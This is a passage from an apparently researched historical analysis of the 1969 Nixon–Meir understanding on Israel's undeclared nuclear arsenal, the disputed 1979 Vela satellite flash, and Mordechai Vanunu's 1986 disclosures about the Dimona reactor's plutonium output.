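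Most senior officials disagreed. Warnke, who stayed on at the Pentagon for a few weeks, urged the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a sustained effort to halt Israel's work on nuclear weapons and missiles. Laird warned colleagues in March that Israel might have both within the year. A Pentagon official, Ralph Earle, proposed a written trade in which Israel would stop certain nuclear and missile activities, give private assurances and eventually sign the NPT. In exchange, Washington would promise steady military aid. Earle drafted the letters for Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir to exchange.

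On 11 April Kissinger ordered a formal review of the question, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He excluded from it the government's arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which supplied experts for the Dimona visits. Burr and Cohen suspect he feared that the arms control director would side with Laird. The State and Defense Departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and promise not to produce nuclear weapons. State wanted to try persuasion first, while Defense wanted tougher demands from the start.

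Even the officials who favoured pressure would have settled for less than disarmament. At a meeting in June, Laird's deputy, David Packard, suggested that Washington could tolerate a secret Israeli research programme if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy weapons. Nobody objected. A paper prepared for Nixon soon afterwards described any attempt to make Israel give up the programme as unrealistic, and aimed instead to stop Israel from assembling complete bombs. It may have been too late even for that, since a CIA official had told the June meeting that Israel would have 25 to 30 missiles by the end of 1970, 10 of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

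Packard argued most forcefully for using the jets as leverage. On 14 July he wrote to Laird that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" that left American security in Israeli hands. He proposed that he and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, first question Rabin without mentioning the Phantoms. If Rabin stonewalled, they would tell him at a second meeting that his silence put future arms supplies in doubt. Packard said that Kissinger, Richardson and the CIA director, Richard Helms, supported him.

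Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior Middle East official, had doubted in April that pressuring Israel would work. He wrote that an open threat to the relationship would cause a political storm at home, and that using arms deliveries as leverage would be "futile and probably counterproductive".

### Kissinger's memorandum of July 1969

In his July 1969 memorandum, Kissinger called public knowledge of Israeli nuclear weapons almost as dangerous as possession and set out what to ask of Israel. According to the Nixon Foundation, the three requests were that Israel sign the NPT soon, accept that "introduction" meant possession, and agree not to deploy the Jericho or any other missile able to carry a nuclear warhead.

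Kissinger thought Israel would not take these requests seriously unless Washington was prepared to withhold something it needed. But he warned, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*, that withholding the Phantom jets would produce "enormous political pressure" in the United States. The administration would then have to give way or explain that Israel was building a bomb, which it hoped to hide. Israel could therefore weaken the threat by making it public. Kissinger recommended sounding out the Israelis first and keeping the threat to withhold the jets in reserve.

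Kissinger's fallback was to persuade Israel to keep its weapons secret. Kissinger (1969), *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, gives two reasons not to tell Israel that this was the American goal, and both describe the later arrangement rather well. First, the United States would be agreeing to ignore the weapons and deliver the jets as long as Israel announced nothing, and that record would be hard to defend. Second, Israel could let the world know indirectly what it had without breaking any promise.

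Burr and Cohen could not establish whether Nixon received the memorandum. *The Rogers Plan*, a chapter in the State Department's official document series, draws on a copy from another file and reports that Kissinger sent it for action and that Nixon approved it as guidance for the talks with Rabin. His approval does not prove that he had already settled for secrecy. But on 16 July Kissinger told Richardson that Nixon was "leery" of using the Phantoms as leverage, which removed the threat from Packard's plan before anyone had spoken to Rabin.

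### The private meeting

Richardson and Packard met Rabin on 29 July. They asked whether Israel would sign the NPT, whether non-introduction meant non-possession, and whether Israel would refrain from producing or deploying the Jericho for three years. Rabin answered none of them. He pointed out that the Dimona visits gave Washington a closer look than it had at any other ally's programme, although the latest visiting team had just complained that Israeli restrictions prevented a full examination. In late August he said the coming Israeli election made the subject difficult, and left it for Meir to discuss with Nixon.

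A week before Meir arrived, the State Department told the White House that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", though some analysts doubted that it had assembled a complete one. American intelligence also had evidence of finished launch sites for the Jericho missile. The department still advised Nixon to ask Israel not to possess nuclear weapons, to sign the NPT and not to deploy missiles.

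Nixon and Meir met alone in the Oval Office on 26 September 1969, while Kissinger was in another meeting with Rabin and the secretary of state, William Rogers. Burr and Cohen believe that neither country's national archives hold a record of what the two leaders agreed. Nixon told the American ambassador to Israel that he had dictated one, but when a member of his staff asked for it that December, Kissinger scrawled that he had never seen it. Geronik (2018) writes that both leaders documented the conversation, but Rabin's memoirs describe the understandings as informal and unrecorded. Meir refused to quote Nixon even years later.

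Cohen and Burr's informed speculation is that Meir probably acknowledged, directly or by implication, that Israel could already make nuclear weapons. Such an admission would fit her long-held view that Israel should tell the Americans the truth and explain its reasons. Nixon said on television in 1992 that he had known for certain that Israel had the bomb, but he did not name his source. It may not have been Meir, because Helms had sent Nixon a sealed envelope earlier in September 1969 that probably contained intelligence on the programme.

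Kissinger's later memoranda to Nixon are firmer evidence, though he knew only what Nixon chose to tell him. He wrote that Nixon had stressed to Meir that Israel should not make a "visible introduction" of nuclear weapons or conduct a test programme. This was close to the definition Rabin had offered Warnke ten months earlier.

### Rabin's answers and the end of the visits

In early October Rabin answered the July questions. He said that Israel would not become a nuclear power, that it would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972, and that its next government would consider the NPT. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin replied only that Israel preferred its own wording. On 15 October he told Richardson that "introduction" meant the transformation of a non-nuclear-weapons country into a nuclear-weapons country.

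Kissinger interpreted this as roughly the promise that NPT members without nuclear weapons make in Article II. Israeli ministers seem to have relied instead on the treaty's definition of a nuclear state. Rabinowitz, in *The Secret Handwritten Memos behind Israel's Nuclear Project*, describes an undated note, apparently by the minister Yigal Allon, about "the agreed term with Kissinger" that Israel was not a nuclear state. Under the treaty, Allon explained, a nuclear state was one that had exploded a bomb or device. The handwriting appears to match Allon's, but historians cannot authenticate the note. If it is genuine, Israel was promising only that it had not tested a nuclear device.

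Kissinger told Nixon in November that Rabin's formula would give them "a rationale for standing down" for their internal record, and that they had pushed Israel as far as they constructively could.

Nixon did approve one more request, that Meir make a vigorous personal effort to win her cabinet's support for the NPT, which makes it less certain that he had promised her in September to drop the subject. On 23 February 1970 Rabin went alone to tell Kissinger that, in light of the September conversation, Israel had "no intention" of signing. He also asked for an assurance that Washington would not tie arms sales to the treaty. Kissinger made no commitment and said he would pass the message to Nixon.

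The White House then decided to end the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials. In June 1970 the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next visit. Laird later recalled that Kissinger kept the proposal from the senior review group because he feared the other members would outvote him.

### The terms and the evidence for them

No single document describes the deal (The Washington Times, 2009), so historians have reconstructed its terms from Kissinger's memoranda and both governments' later actions. In the usual version, given in Cohen and Perkovich's *The Obama-Netanyahu Meeting* (2009), Meir told Nixon that Israel had the bomb and pledged to keep it untested, undeclared and out of political view. Nixon agreed to end the visits and stop pressing Israel to join the NPT. Axios' *Biden and Israeli PM renewed agreement on covert nuclear program* (2021)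 adds an Israeli promise not to threaten nuclear strikes.

| Reconstructed term | Evidence | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Israel would not test | Kissinger's account of Nixon's request, and Rabin's 1968 definition | Strong |
| Israel would not declare or display its weapons | Kissinger's phrase "visible introduction", and Israel's later conduct | Strong |
| Israel would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972 | Rabin's October 1969 reply | Documented, but temporary |
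| Israel would not threaten nuclear strikes | Axios, more than 50 years later | Weak as a term of the 1969 deal |
| Meir told Nixon that Israel had the bomb | Her earlier views, and Nixon's 1992 remark | Plausible, but unproven |
| Washington would stop pressing Israel on the NPT | Rabin's February 1970 message, and later American conduct | Strong as an outcome, weaker as a promise made in September |
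| Washington would end the visits | The White House stopped them in 1970 | Certain as an outcome, inferred as a promise |
| Washington would attach no nuclear conditions to arms sales | Nixon's refusal to use the Phantoms | Practice in 1969, with no known promise |

Israel no longer faced inspections or pressure to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it received the jets without new conditions. Washington avoided the emergence of a sixth declared nuclear power and the Soviet response that Kissinger feared. Both governments also kept their public policies, with the United States still calling for every country to join the NPT and Israel repeating its pledge.

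### A restraint or a giveaway?

Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, see the understanding as part of a real but only partly successful effort to limit proliferation. They argue that Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent tests and other further steps. *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, a review of Rabinowitz's book on these informal deals, is more critical of US policy and argues that the United States deliberately ignored friendly countries' nuclear programmes as long as they did not test, because it put strategic and commercial interests first.

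Israel has never openly broken the terms, but Nixon may not deserve much credit for that, because the understanding mostly committed Israel to what it already preferred. Israel had decided by late 1966 not to test, and Rabin had offered Johnson's negotiator much the same definition that Nixon accepted.

That promise still had some value because leaders such as Peres and Dayan were willing to consider a test or demonstration. Their opponents could now warn that either would endanger the arrangement with Washington.

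Critics can fairly say that Nixon conceded more than he needed to. He gave up the visits to Dimona and the pressure to sign the NPT in exchange for restraints that Israel had largely offered already. Burr and Cohen conclude that refusing to use the Phantom jets as pressure left him with "no leverage whatsoever".

Israel had improvised its first devices in 1967, so American pressure in 1969 could not have stopped the first bomb. It might still have limited the size of the arsenal, delayed the Jericho missile or brought IAEA inspectors to Dimona.

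### Would Israel have traded the bomb for jets or a guarantee?

Israel badly wanted the Phantoms and had asked for the first deliveries a month early. In February 1970, Rabin asked for an assurance that arms sales would stay separate from the NPT, which suggests he took the possibility of a link seriously. Sisco and Kissinger may therefore have been too pessimistic about whether delaying the planes would influence Israel. They were probably right that a delay would be politically risky, since Israel had strong support in the United States and Nixon could not explain the delay without revealing the reason.

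Using the jets as leverage might have gotten Israel to sign the NPT without getting it to disarm. Kissinger thought he might persuade Israel to sign by pointing to loopholes that would let weapons research continue. But as a member, Israel would have had to surrender its bombs or hide them from IAEA inspectors. If it had hidden them, the NPT would have begun with a secret violator, which could have hurt the treaty more than Israel's absence. Withholding the jets for long would also have weakened Israel's conventional forces and given it more reason to rely on nuclear weapons.

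A security guarantee would have addressed Israel's motive for seeking nuclear weapons more directly. Ben-Gurion asked Kennedy for one in 1963 but did not get it. Cohen and Burr ask how Washington, unwilling to guarantee Israel's borders, could deny it the ultimate defence. The released records of the 1969 debate show no offer of a formal guarantee, and Earle's draft bargain promised only continued military aid.

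South Korea and Taiwan gave way to American pressure in the 1970s, but unlike Israel, both had defence treaties with the United States that they were afraid to lose, and neither had finished a bomb. An American guarantee might have persuaded Israel to stop in 1963, before Dimona's reactor was running. By 1969, it would have had to replace weapons that Israelis saw as their last protection against destruction, and which did not depend on an American president's decision. Israel probably would have refused, though jets and a guarantee together might have slowed the programme. Nobody can be sure, because Nixon never made the offer or the threat.

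### How the deal passed from one president to the next

The deal was unwritten, so each new president could have abandoned it or not known about it. When Jimmy Carter took office in 1977, Israel was worried enough to ask Kissinger to brief Carter personally. Axios reports that Presidents Ford, Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton repeated the understanding orally at their first meetings with Israeli prime ministers. *Israel and the NPT*, a study based on archives in four countries, finds that the usual story that every president renewed the understanding is mostly accurate, but that the elder Bush seems to be a glaring exception.

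Officials who had never seen the terms also helped preserve the deal. In 1975, State Department officials refused to tell Congress, even in a classified setting, that Israel had the bomb, although the CIA had concluded that it did. They feared that a leaked statement would have "the effect of fact" and cause trouble in the Middle East and among American allies. Later in the 1970s, new American aid laws gave officials another reason to avoid the subject.

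President Clinton put the promise in writing in October 1998, in a secret letter that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu requested while negotiating with the Palestinians at Wye River in Maryland. Cohen and Perkovich, citing the Israeli journalist Aluf Benn, write that Clinton promised to be sympathetic to Israel's "strategic deterrence capabilities" and to consult Israel before launching arms control initiatives. Israel was worried that a proposed treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear weapons might cap its arsenal or expose it.

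Clinton signed the letter again for Netanyahu's successor, Ehud Barak. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump each signed one too, according to Entous (2018) in the *New Yorker* report *How Trump and Three Other U.S. Presidents Protected Israel’s Worst-Kept Secret*. Axios reports that President Joe Biden and Prime Minister Naftali Bennett reaffirmed the understandings in August 2021 but does not mention a signature, so the common claim that every president since Clinton has signed goes slightly beyond the evidence.

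The letters refer only vaguely to Israel's "deterrent" (Wilner, 2018, *Trump signed letter declining to press Israel on nuclear question*). Israeli officials take them as a commitment not to press Israel over its arsenal. According to World Israel News, American officials see them as accepting Israel's argument that it cannot disarm under present conditions in the Middle East. On that reading, a president could raise the subject again if those conditions changed.

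Israel has usually had to remind each new U.S. administration of the understanding. When Trump's aides arrived in 2017, they found no copies of the earlier letters because the previous staff had sent them to the archives, according to The Forward's *Revealed*, but the Israelis had kept theirs. Ambassador Ron Dermer came to the White House to arrange a new signature on the day that Michael Flynn, the national security adviser, was due to resign. Trump's staff did not know about the understanding and, according to Axios, thought the Israelis were trying to blindside them.

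Rose Gottemoeller, an American assistant secretary of state, caused similar alarm in Israel on 5 May 2009 when she named it among four countries that the United States wanted in the NPT. A Bush administration official had also named Israel in a 2004 speech to the treaty's members, but this time Israelis spent a week debating whether Obama meant to abandon the 1969 deal. Obama signed the letter later that month, at his first meeting with Netanyahu.

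## Does tolerance distort detection? The flash of 22 September 1979

Under the 1969 understanding, Israel was not to test a nuclear weapon. Ten years later, an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans that looked like a small nuclear explosion, and Israel was one of two obvious suspects. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, but many government scientists and intelligence analysts disagreed. The case is therefore a good test of whether protecting an ally's secret affects how officials read evidence.

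### How a Vela satellite recognises an explosion

The United States launched its Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to detect violations of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Israel and South Africa had both joined it. Vela 6911, which recorded the flash, observed the Earth from about 110,000 kilometres up with two light sensors called bhangmeters, one more sensitive than the other. They started recording when a light was bright enough and brightened fast enough.

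Wright and De Geer (2017), in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, explain why a nuclear explosion in air produces two peaks of light:

1. Within a microsecond, the bomb becomes a plasma at about 10 million degrees. Its X-rays heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, and a fireball forms.
2. The fireball expands behind a shock front. The front gives off more light as its surface grows and less as it cools. Growth wins at first, which makes the first peak, and then cooling wins and the light fades. Meanwhile the opaque front hides the hotter gas inside.
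3. As the front cools further it becomes transparent, and light from the interior escapes. This makes the second peak, which fades as the whole fireball cools.

The second peak lasts about a hundred times longer than the first and contains 99 per cent of the energy. A natural event might match the brightness or the timing, but probably not both. The timing also indicates the size of the explosion. On 22 September 1979 the light reached its minimum after 5 milliseconds and its second peak after 53, which implies a yield of 1 to 2 kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

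According to *Double Flash* (Krzyzaniak, 2019), Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, all from known nuclear tests. Even so, 41 correct detections are compatible with an error rate of several per cent. Vela 6911 was also ten years old and more than two years past its design lifetime.

### A signal with one anomaly

The two sensors' readings matched closely for the first peak but not for the second. The more sensitive sensor recorded a second peak higher than the first, as an explosion in the air would produce, while the other recorded two peaks of similar height, as a surface explosion would.

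No other satellite detected the flash, perhaps because cloud hid it or it was outside their view. It was too faint to trigger the instrument on Vela 6911 that would have located it, so the source could have been anywhere in an area several thousand kilometres wide.

The CIA asked three scientists to examine the signal. In October they judged it consistent with a nuclear explosion, and one of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, put the odds at two to one in favour (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). Air Force planes took several days to start looking for fallout and found none. New Zealand scientists reported fresh fission products in rainwater, then discovered that their samples were contaminated.

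### The White House panel

Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Press limited them to technical questions, chiefly whether a natural event or a false alarm could explain the signal. They began work on 1 November 1979, a week after the story leaked to the news media.

The panel's main argument was that the two sensors' readings did not match as expected during the second peak. Readings from two sensors recording the same distant light should keep a fixed relationship, so whenever one returns to an earlier value, the other should too. This held for the first peak and for twelve earlier explosions recorded by Vela 6911. The panel took the mismatch in the second peak as a sign that the light came from something close enough to the satellite for the 30 centimetres or so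 between the sensors to affect their readings.

The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors. One or a few fast fragments would have made the first peak, and a slower cloud of debris the second. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, nicknamed the "zoo", and the panel thought this was probably another.

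In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". It could not calculate the likelihood, and it offered the meteoroid as a reasonable but unproven explanation. One member told a reporter that the panel had initially put the odds at four to one in favor of an explosion, but ended up putting them at four to one against.

### Was it a meteoroid?

Wright and De Geer, an Australian and a Swedish scientist, reexamined the technical reports after the government declassified parts of them. They found that the panel had failed to mention a fault in the satellite's memory. From July 1972 to March 1978, Vela 6911 lost the second half of every recording, which for most explosions included most of the second peak. It recorded only one confirmed test between the repair and the 1979 flash, and that one was too faint for the less sensitive sensor. The panel therefore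 had no recent explosion to compare with the disputed part of the signal.

They offer another reason for the mismatch. The satellite normally cancelled out background sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered the sensors. The background light then rose or fell as the satellite rotated, distorting the recording. This usually began after about 60 to 100 milliseconds, too late to affect a peak at 53 milliseconds. But tests after the flash showed the distortion starting at 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once as early as 2. The panel had cut off its twelve comparison recordings where the distortion began, so those recordings could not show whether an early start would produce the same mismatch.

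The meteoroid explanation also has problems. The sensors were on the side facing the Earth, and solar panels covered most of the rest of the satellite. Only six of the 24 panels were next to the sensors, and most debris from a hit on those six would have flown away from the sensors' view. The White House panel published no model of a collision that reproduced the signal. A contractor tried to reproduce it with a single drifting fragment and called that explanation "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason".

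Wright and De Geer's statistical argument is weaker. Of 83 zoo events, about 39 were as faint as the flash and 3 lasted long enough. If the two properties are independent, the chance of both is 39/83 × 3/83, or 1.7 per cent, which is about once in 60 events. Wright and De Geer say such an event should occur once in 5,000. Brightness and duration alone therefore do not exclude a zoo event. The first peak is better evidence, because no zoo event had matched a nuclear explosion's first peak on both sensors.

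Several American teams reproduced the signal with a model of a 1-to-2-kiloton explosion at the surface. A heavy mass around the bomb, perhaps on a barge, could explain why the first peak rose unusually slowly. This model also has gaps, since in one calculation 100 tons of surrounding seawater made the first peak disappear.

Richard Muller, the panel's youngest member, still rejects the nuclear explanation. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes a 2019 conference of former officials and scientists where he said that false signals with two humps were common and put the chance of an explosion "as close to zero as it gets". De Geer answered that none of the false signals had a true nuclear double pulse. The published evidence favours De Geer, but it includes full recordings of only a few false signals.

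### Sound from the southern ocean

The Naval Research Laboratory looked for the sound of an explosion. Sound travels slowest in the ocean at a depth of roughly a kilometre. Sound waves above or below that depth bend back towards it, so they can travel thousands of kilometres with little loss.

In a companion paper with the same main title, De Geer and Wright (2018) reconstruct the laboratory's findings from a declassified letter. Three underwater microphones near Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, picked up a sharp burst at 02:43 Greenwich time, 110 minutes after the flash. The way the signal had spread out implied a journey of about 10,000 kilometres. At 1.5 kilometres a second, that takes 111 minutes:

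10,000 km ÷ 1.5 km/s ≈ 6,670 seconds ≈ 111 minutes

The match is striking but less exact than it looks, because a 10 per cent error in the distance would move the start by 11 minutes. The direction is also hard to explain, because the laboratory placed the explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African territory southeast of Ascension, but the sound arrived from the south-southwest. De Geer and Wright propose that it bounced off an underwater ridge near the South Sandwich Islands. Sound travelling directly from the Prince Edward Islands, about 6,500 kilometres away, would have arrived more than half an hour earlier.

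The laboratory's research director, Alan Berman, told the White House in December 1980 that there seemed to have been a large explosion south of Ascension (Berman, *Letter from US Naval Research Lab Director Alan Berman on Hydroacoustic Evidence*). He thought the recorded sounds resembled those of French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The panel called them weak, only a few decibels above the background, while the laboratory reported a signal-to-noise ratio above 300. Outsiders can't tell who was right without the recordings. The laboratory finished its 300-page report in June 1980, a month after the panel's, and it was still classified in 2020.

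### Iodine in Australian sheep

Iodine-131 forms when uranium or plutonium splits, and half of it decays every eight days, so finding it suggests recent fission. Grazing sheep concentrate it in their thyroid glands. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, regularly tested glands from sheep slaughtered in Melbourne.

A sample from 22 October 1979 measured 0.67 picocuries per gram, with an uncertainty of 0.25. French tests in the Pacific had produced readings of 100 to 1,000. Van Middlesworth at first thought he had found no iodine-131. He changed his mind in February 1980, when he remeasured the October and November glands and found the faint signal gone, as it would be if iodine-131 had decayed.

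Analysts then disagreed about how far the signal stood above the background. Van Middlesworth put it at six standard deviations, a Naval Research Laboratory team at five and Harold Beck of the Energy Department at one. In February 1981 they settled on 3.1, which random variation alone would produce about once in a thousand measurements. Beck also worried that decay products of radon, a naturally occurring gas, might have caused the signal.

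De Geer and Wright added together the spectra of three samples and found peaks at both energies expected from iodine-131, though noise distorted the smaller peak. They also cite a wind analysis by American government scientists, which found that air from the Prince Edward Islands would have reached southeastern Australia on 26 September. About 5 millimetres of rain fell on sheep pastures there that day. Only about a tenth of any iodine-131 that fell with the rain would have remained by 22 October, which could help explain the low reading.

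The iodine in the sheep supports the case for an explosion, but the signal is too faint to prove one without the flash. Combining it with the sound is also risky, because researchers looked for both already knowing when the flash had happened, and a wide enough search will turn up some coincidences. Even so, a small nuclear test is more likely than three unrelated events to explain the flash, the sound and the iodine.

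### Whose explosion?

At the time, many people inside the government thought so too. The CIA put the probability of a test at 90 per cent or more. In a conversation with Martin, recorded in *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980), Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a whitewash "due to political considerations". John Deutch, then under secretary of energy and later head of the CIA, disagreed and still believed in 2019 that there had been no test.

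On the day of the flash, Carter wrote in his diary that it was either South Africa, "Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". On 27 February 1980 he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb. Cohen and Burr read the later entry as Carter's own view, although the sentence records only what his scientists believed.

Officials suspected South Africa first. It was close to the likely site of the flash, and in 1977 a Soviet satellite had spotted what looked like a South African nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. But John Despres, who followed nuclear proliferation for the CIA, doubted that South Africa had enough enriched uranium for the device it had designed. The historian Anna-Mart van Wyk thinks South Africa had enough for a test but no complete device. Israel had plenty of plutonium and may have wanted to test a small or advanced weapon.

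The evidence linking Israel to the flash is mostly hearsay. In February 1980 Dan Raviv of CBS reported that Israel had carried out the test with South African help. His sources were an Israeli politician and a manuscript that Israeli censors later banned. Israel took away his press credentials. Anselm Yaron, an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT, reportedly told Ruina much the same. Ruina passed this to Washington, where officials dismissed it as speculation.

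Deutch and the head of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, said they knew of no intercept about a test. Cohen replies that there may have been nothing to intercept, because so few Israelis would have known about a test. If the flash was a test, Israel is the country most likely to have conducted it, but that conclusion depends more on who had the means than on direct evidence.

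#### What Israel and South Africa shared

South African sources have confirmed that South Africa supplied Israel with natural uranium and that Israel gave South Africa a small amount of tritium. These transfers show that the two countries cooperated on nuclear matters, but there is little hard evidence that they designed or tested a weapon together.

The United States had asked Israel about nuclear cooperation with South Africa in August 1977, after the Kalahari discovery. An Israeli official replied on behalf of Prime Minister Menachem Begin that Israel had never cooperated with South Africa on nuclear explosives, but he would not describe the two countries' other nuclear dealings. The State Department noticed that his assurance did not clearly cover help with a test and told its embassy to ask again.

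Carter then ended the questioning for the time being. His nuclear negotiator, Gerard Smith, warned that if awkward connections emerged later, critics could accuse the United States of "indirect complicity". When the flash came two years later, Washington knew less about relations between the two suspects than it might have if it had kept asking.

### What a finding would have cost Carter

A confirmed Israeli test would have violated the Partial Test Ban Treaty and triggered the Glenn Amendment, an American law that penalised nuclear explosions by cutting off aid. It could also have endangered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, which Carter had brokered and the two countries had signed only six months earlier. Burr and Cohen think sanctions on Israel would have been a political catastrophe for Carter.

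A finding against South Africa would also have caused diplomatic problems for Washington. African governments would have demanded wider sanctions, and Washington was trying to persuade South Africa to join the NPT while negotiating over Rhodesia and Namibia. Yet officials discussed responses to South Africa within hours, and the first options paper did not mention Israel by name. Burr and Cohen attribute the omission partly to the taboo around Israel's weapons and partly to how little most diplomats knew about them. Tolerance of Israel's arsenal probably narrowed the early discussion in this respect.

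The panel's preliminary findings, in January 1980, eased the problem. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance promptly approved new nuclear talks with South Africa.

### Uncertain and convenient

Critics of the panel often run together two claims, that the science was uncertain and that officials welcomed the uncertainty. Both can be true.

The uncertainty was real, since the sensors gave conflicting readings, the planes found no fallout, and the acoustic analysis was unfinished when the panel reported. Steve Aoki, then an analyst at Livermore National Laboratory, found the evidence suggestive but poorly corroborated. He called "not proven" a comfortable verdict, though not necessarily a wrong one.

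There is also good evidence that the uncertainty was welcome. A State Department planner wrote in October 1979 that even a 15 to 30 per cent chance of a technical malfunction would make a big difference. Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide who specialised in proliferation, recalled a senior State Department official telling him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the flash a test.

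It is much harder to show that anyone told the panel what to conclude. Muller says he saw no pressure and finds the idea laughable. Despres thought pressure was unnecessary because the evidence fell short of what the government would need before acting, which suited the government politically.

The choice of question may have mattered more than any pressure on the panel. Jerry Mullins, a former Livermore analyst, remembered asking Ruina in 1985 why the panel had not assigned probabilities to the competing explanations. Ruina answered that his job was to see whether there was "any other explanation than a nuclear explosion". Muller says the other members did not share this view. But a panel that asks only whether something else could have caused a signal will nearly always find a possible cause, and it will still not know which cause is more likely.

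#### The price of a positive finding

Let *A* be the harm from accusing an innocent country, and *M* the harm from ignoring a real test. A government that weighs only these has an incentive to announce a test when the probability that one took place is above *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent, and Garwin's odds of two to one would be enough.

Now add a cost *C* that the government pays for any announcement, right or wrong, such as a ruptured alliance. The threshold becomes:

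(*A* + *C*) ÷ (*A* + *M*)

If *A* and *M* are still equal and *C* is half as large as either, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. The CIA's estimate of 90 per cent would exceed it, but Garwin's estimate of 67 per cent would not. If *C* is as large as *M*, no evidence is strong enough.

A government can follow this rule without misreading the science, but it distorts the science if it presents "not certain enough to act on" as "probably did not happen". Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the panel, later described its conclusion as not proven, but the report had said that the signal was probably not nuclear. The Carter administration let that stand as its semi-official position, even after Carter had written privately that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had conducted a test.

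Tolerance did not stop officials from investigating. The Naval Research Laboratory put about 75 people on the sound analysis, and its director briefed the panel in December 1980. In early 1981 the panel wrote a supplementary report. Muller remembers that it covered the new sound analysis and the sheep. He has urged historians to get it released, but by 2020 they had not found a copy.

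## What an insider's evidence changed: Mordechai Vanunu in 1986

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona from 1976 to 1985, gave the public its first detailed account of Israel's nuclear programme from someone who had worked inside it. He supplied the *Sunday Times* of London with about 60 photographs, the layout of the plant and figures for its output. Neither the American visits to Dimona nor the 1979 flash had produced firm public evidence of Israeli weapons. Most public estimates of Israel's plutonium still draw on Vanunu's account.

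### What Vanunu saw and photographed

Vanunu was born in Marrakesh and came to Israel with his family in 1963. He worked in Machon 2, the building that hid the reprocessing plant. *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor* (Glaser and Miller, 2011) summarises his account, in which technicians there separated plutonium from used fuel, turned it into metal and shaped it into weapon parts. Others enriched lithium-6, which becomes tritium when it absorbs neutrons in a reactor.

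Vanunu opposed Israel's 1982 war in Lebanon and campaigned for equal rights for its Arab citizens. According to Hall's *40 years later* (2026), Dimona's security office questioned him three times in 1984. The centre laid him off in early 1985, but his trade union got him his job back. That September he smuggled in a camera and, on two consecutive nights, took pictures that included a control room and models of bomb components. He left the job in October.

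Vanunu knew much more about making plutonium than about making bombs. Albright (2015), in *Israel's Military Plutonium Inventory*, notes that he never claimed to have seen a finished weapon or to know what the components were for. Vanunu also said that Dimona enriched uranium with centrifuges and lasers, but he had no access to the areas where this supposedly happened.

### How the newspaper tested his account

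Vanunu left Israel in January 1986 and settled in Sydney, where he met a freelance journalist who offered his story to the *Sunday Times*. The newspaper had recently published forged Hitler diaries, and its reporter Peter Hounam knew that another such mistake could be ruinous. Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu* that he flew to Australia to question the technician before bringing him to London. Another reporter went to Israel and found neighbours and university acquaintances who recognised Vanunu from a photograph.

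The newspaper then asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to interview Vanunu and look for scientific errors. Barnaby found the account "totally convincing". He thought the details showed that Vanunu had worked on the processes himself, and that the flow rates Vanunu quoted matched the amounts of plutonium. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript and said there should no longer be any doubt that Israel was a "fully fledged nuclear weapons state".

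These checks were good at catching an impostor, because someone inventing the story would have struggled to describe a reprocessing plant consistently to a physicist. They were weaker at testing Vanunu's figures for the plant's output, because Barnaby and Taylor had no measurements of their own and could only judge whether the figures agreed with one another.

On 5 October 1986, the *Sunday Times* reported that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the previous estimate, and was making 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. It added that Israel had almost certainly begun making thermonuclear weapons, which use a fission bomb to set off a much larger fusion explosion. Vanunu's evidence about lithium and tritium fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because those materials can also boost an ordinary fission bomb.

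### The plutonium calculation

A reactor's heat output largely determines how much plutonium it makes, because splitting atoms releases both heat and the neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium. A reactor like Dimona's makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, which is the heat from running at one megawatt for a day.

Israel gave the reactor's power as 26 megawatts. If it ran for 300 days a year, it would make:

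26 megawatts × 300 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 7,000 grams, or 7 kilograms a year

That is enough for one weapon a year, or perhaps two with an efficient design. The power needed to make 40 kilograms is:

40,000 grams ÷ (300 days × 0.9 grams) ≈ 148 megawatts

The newspaper accordingly reported that the reactor was probably running at 150 megawatts, nearly six times its stated power.

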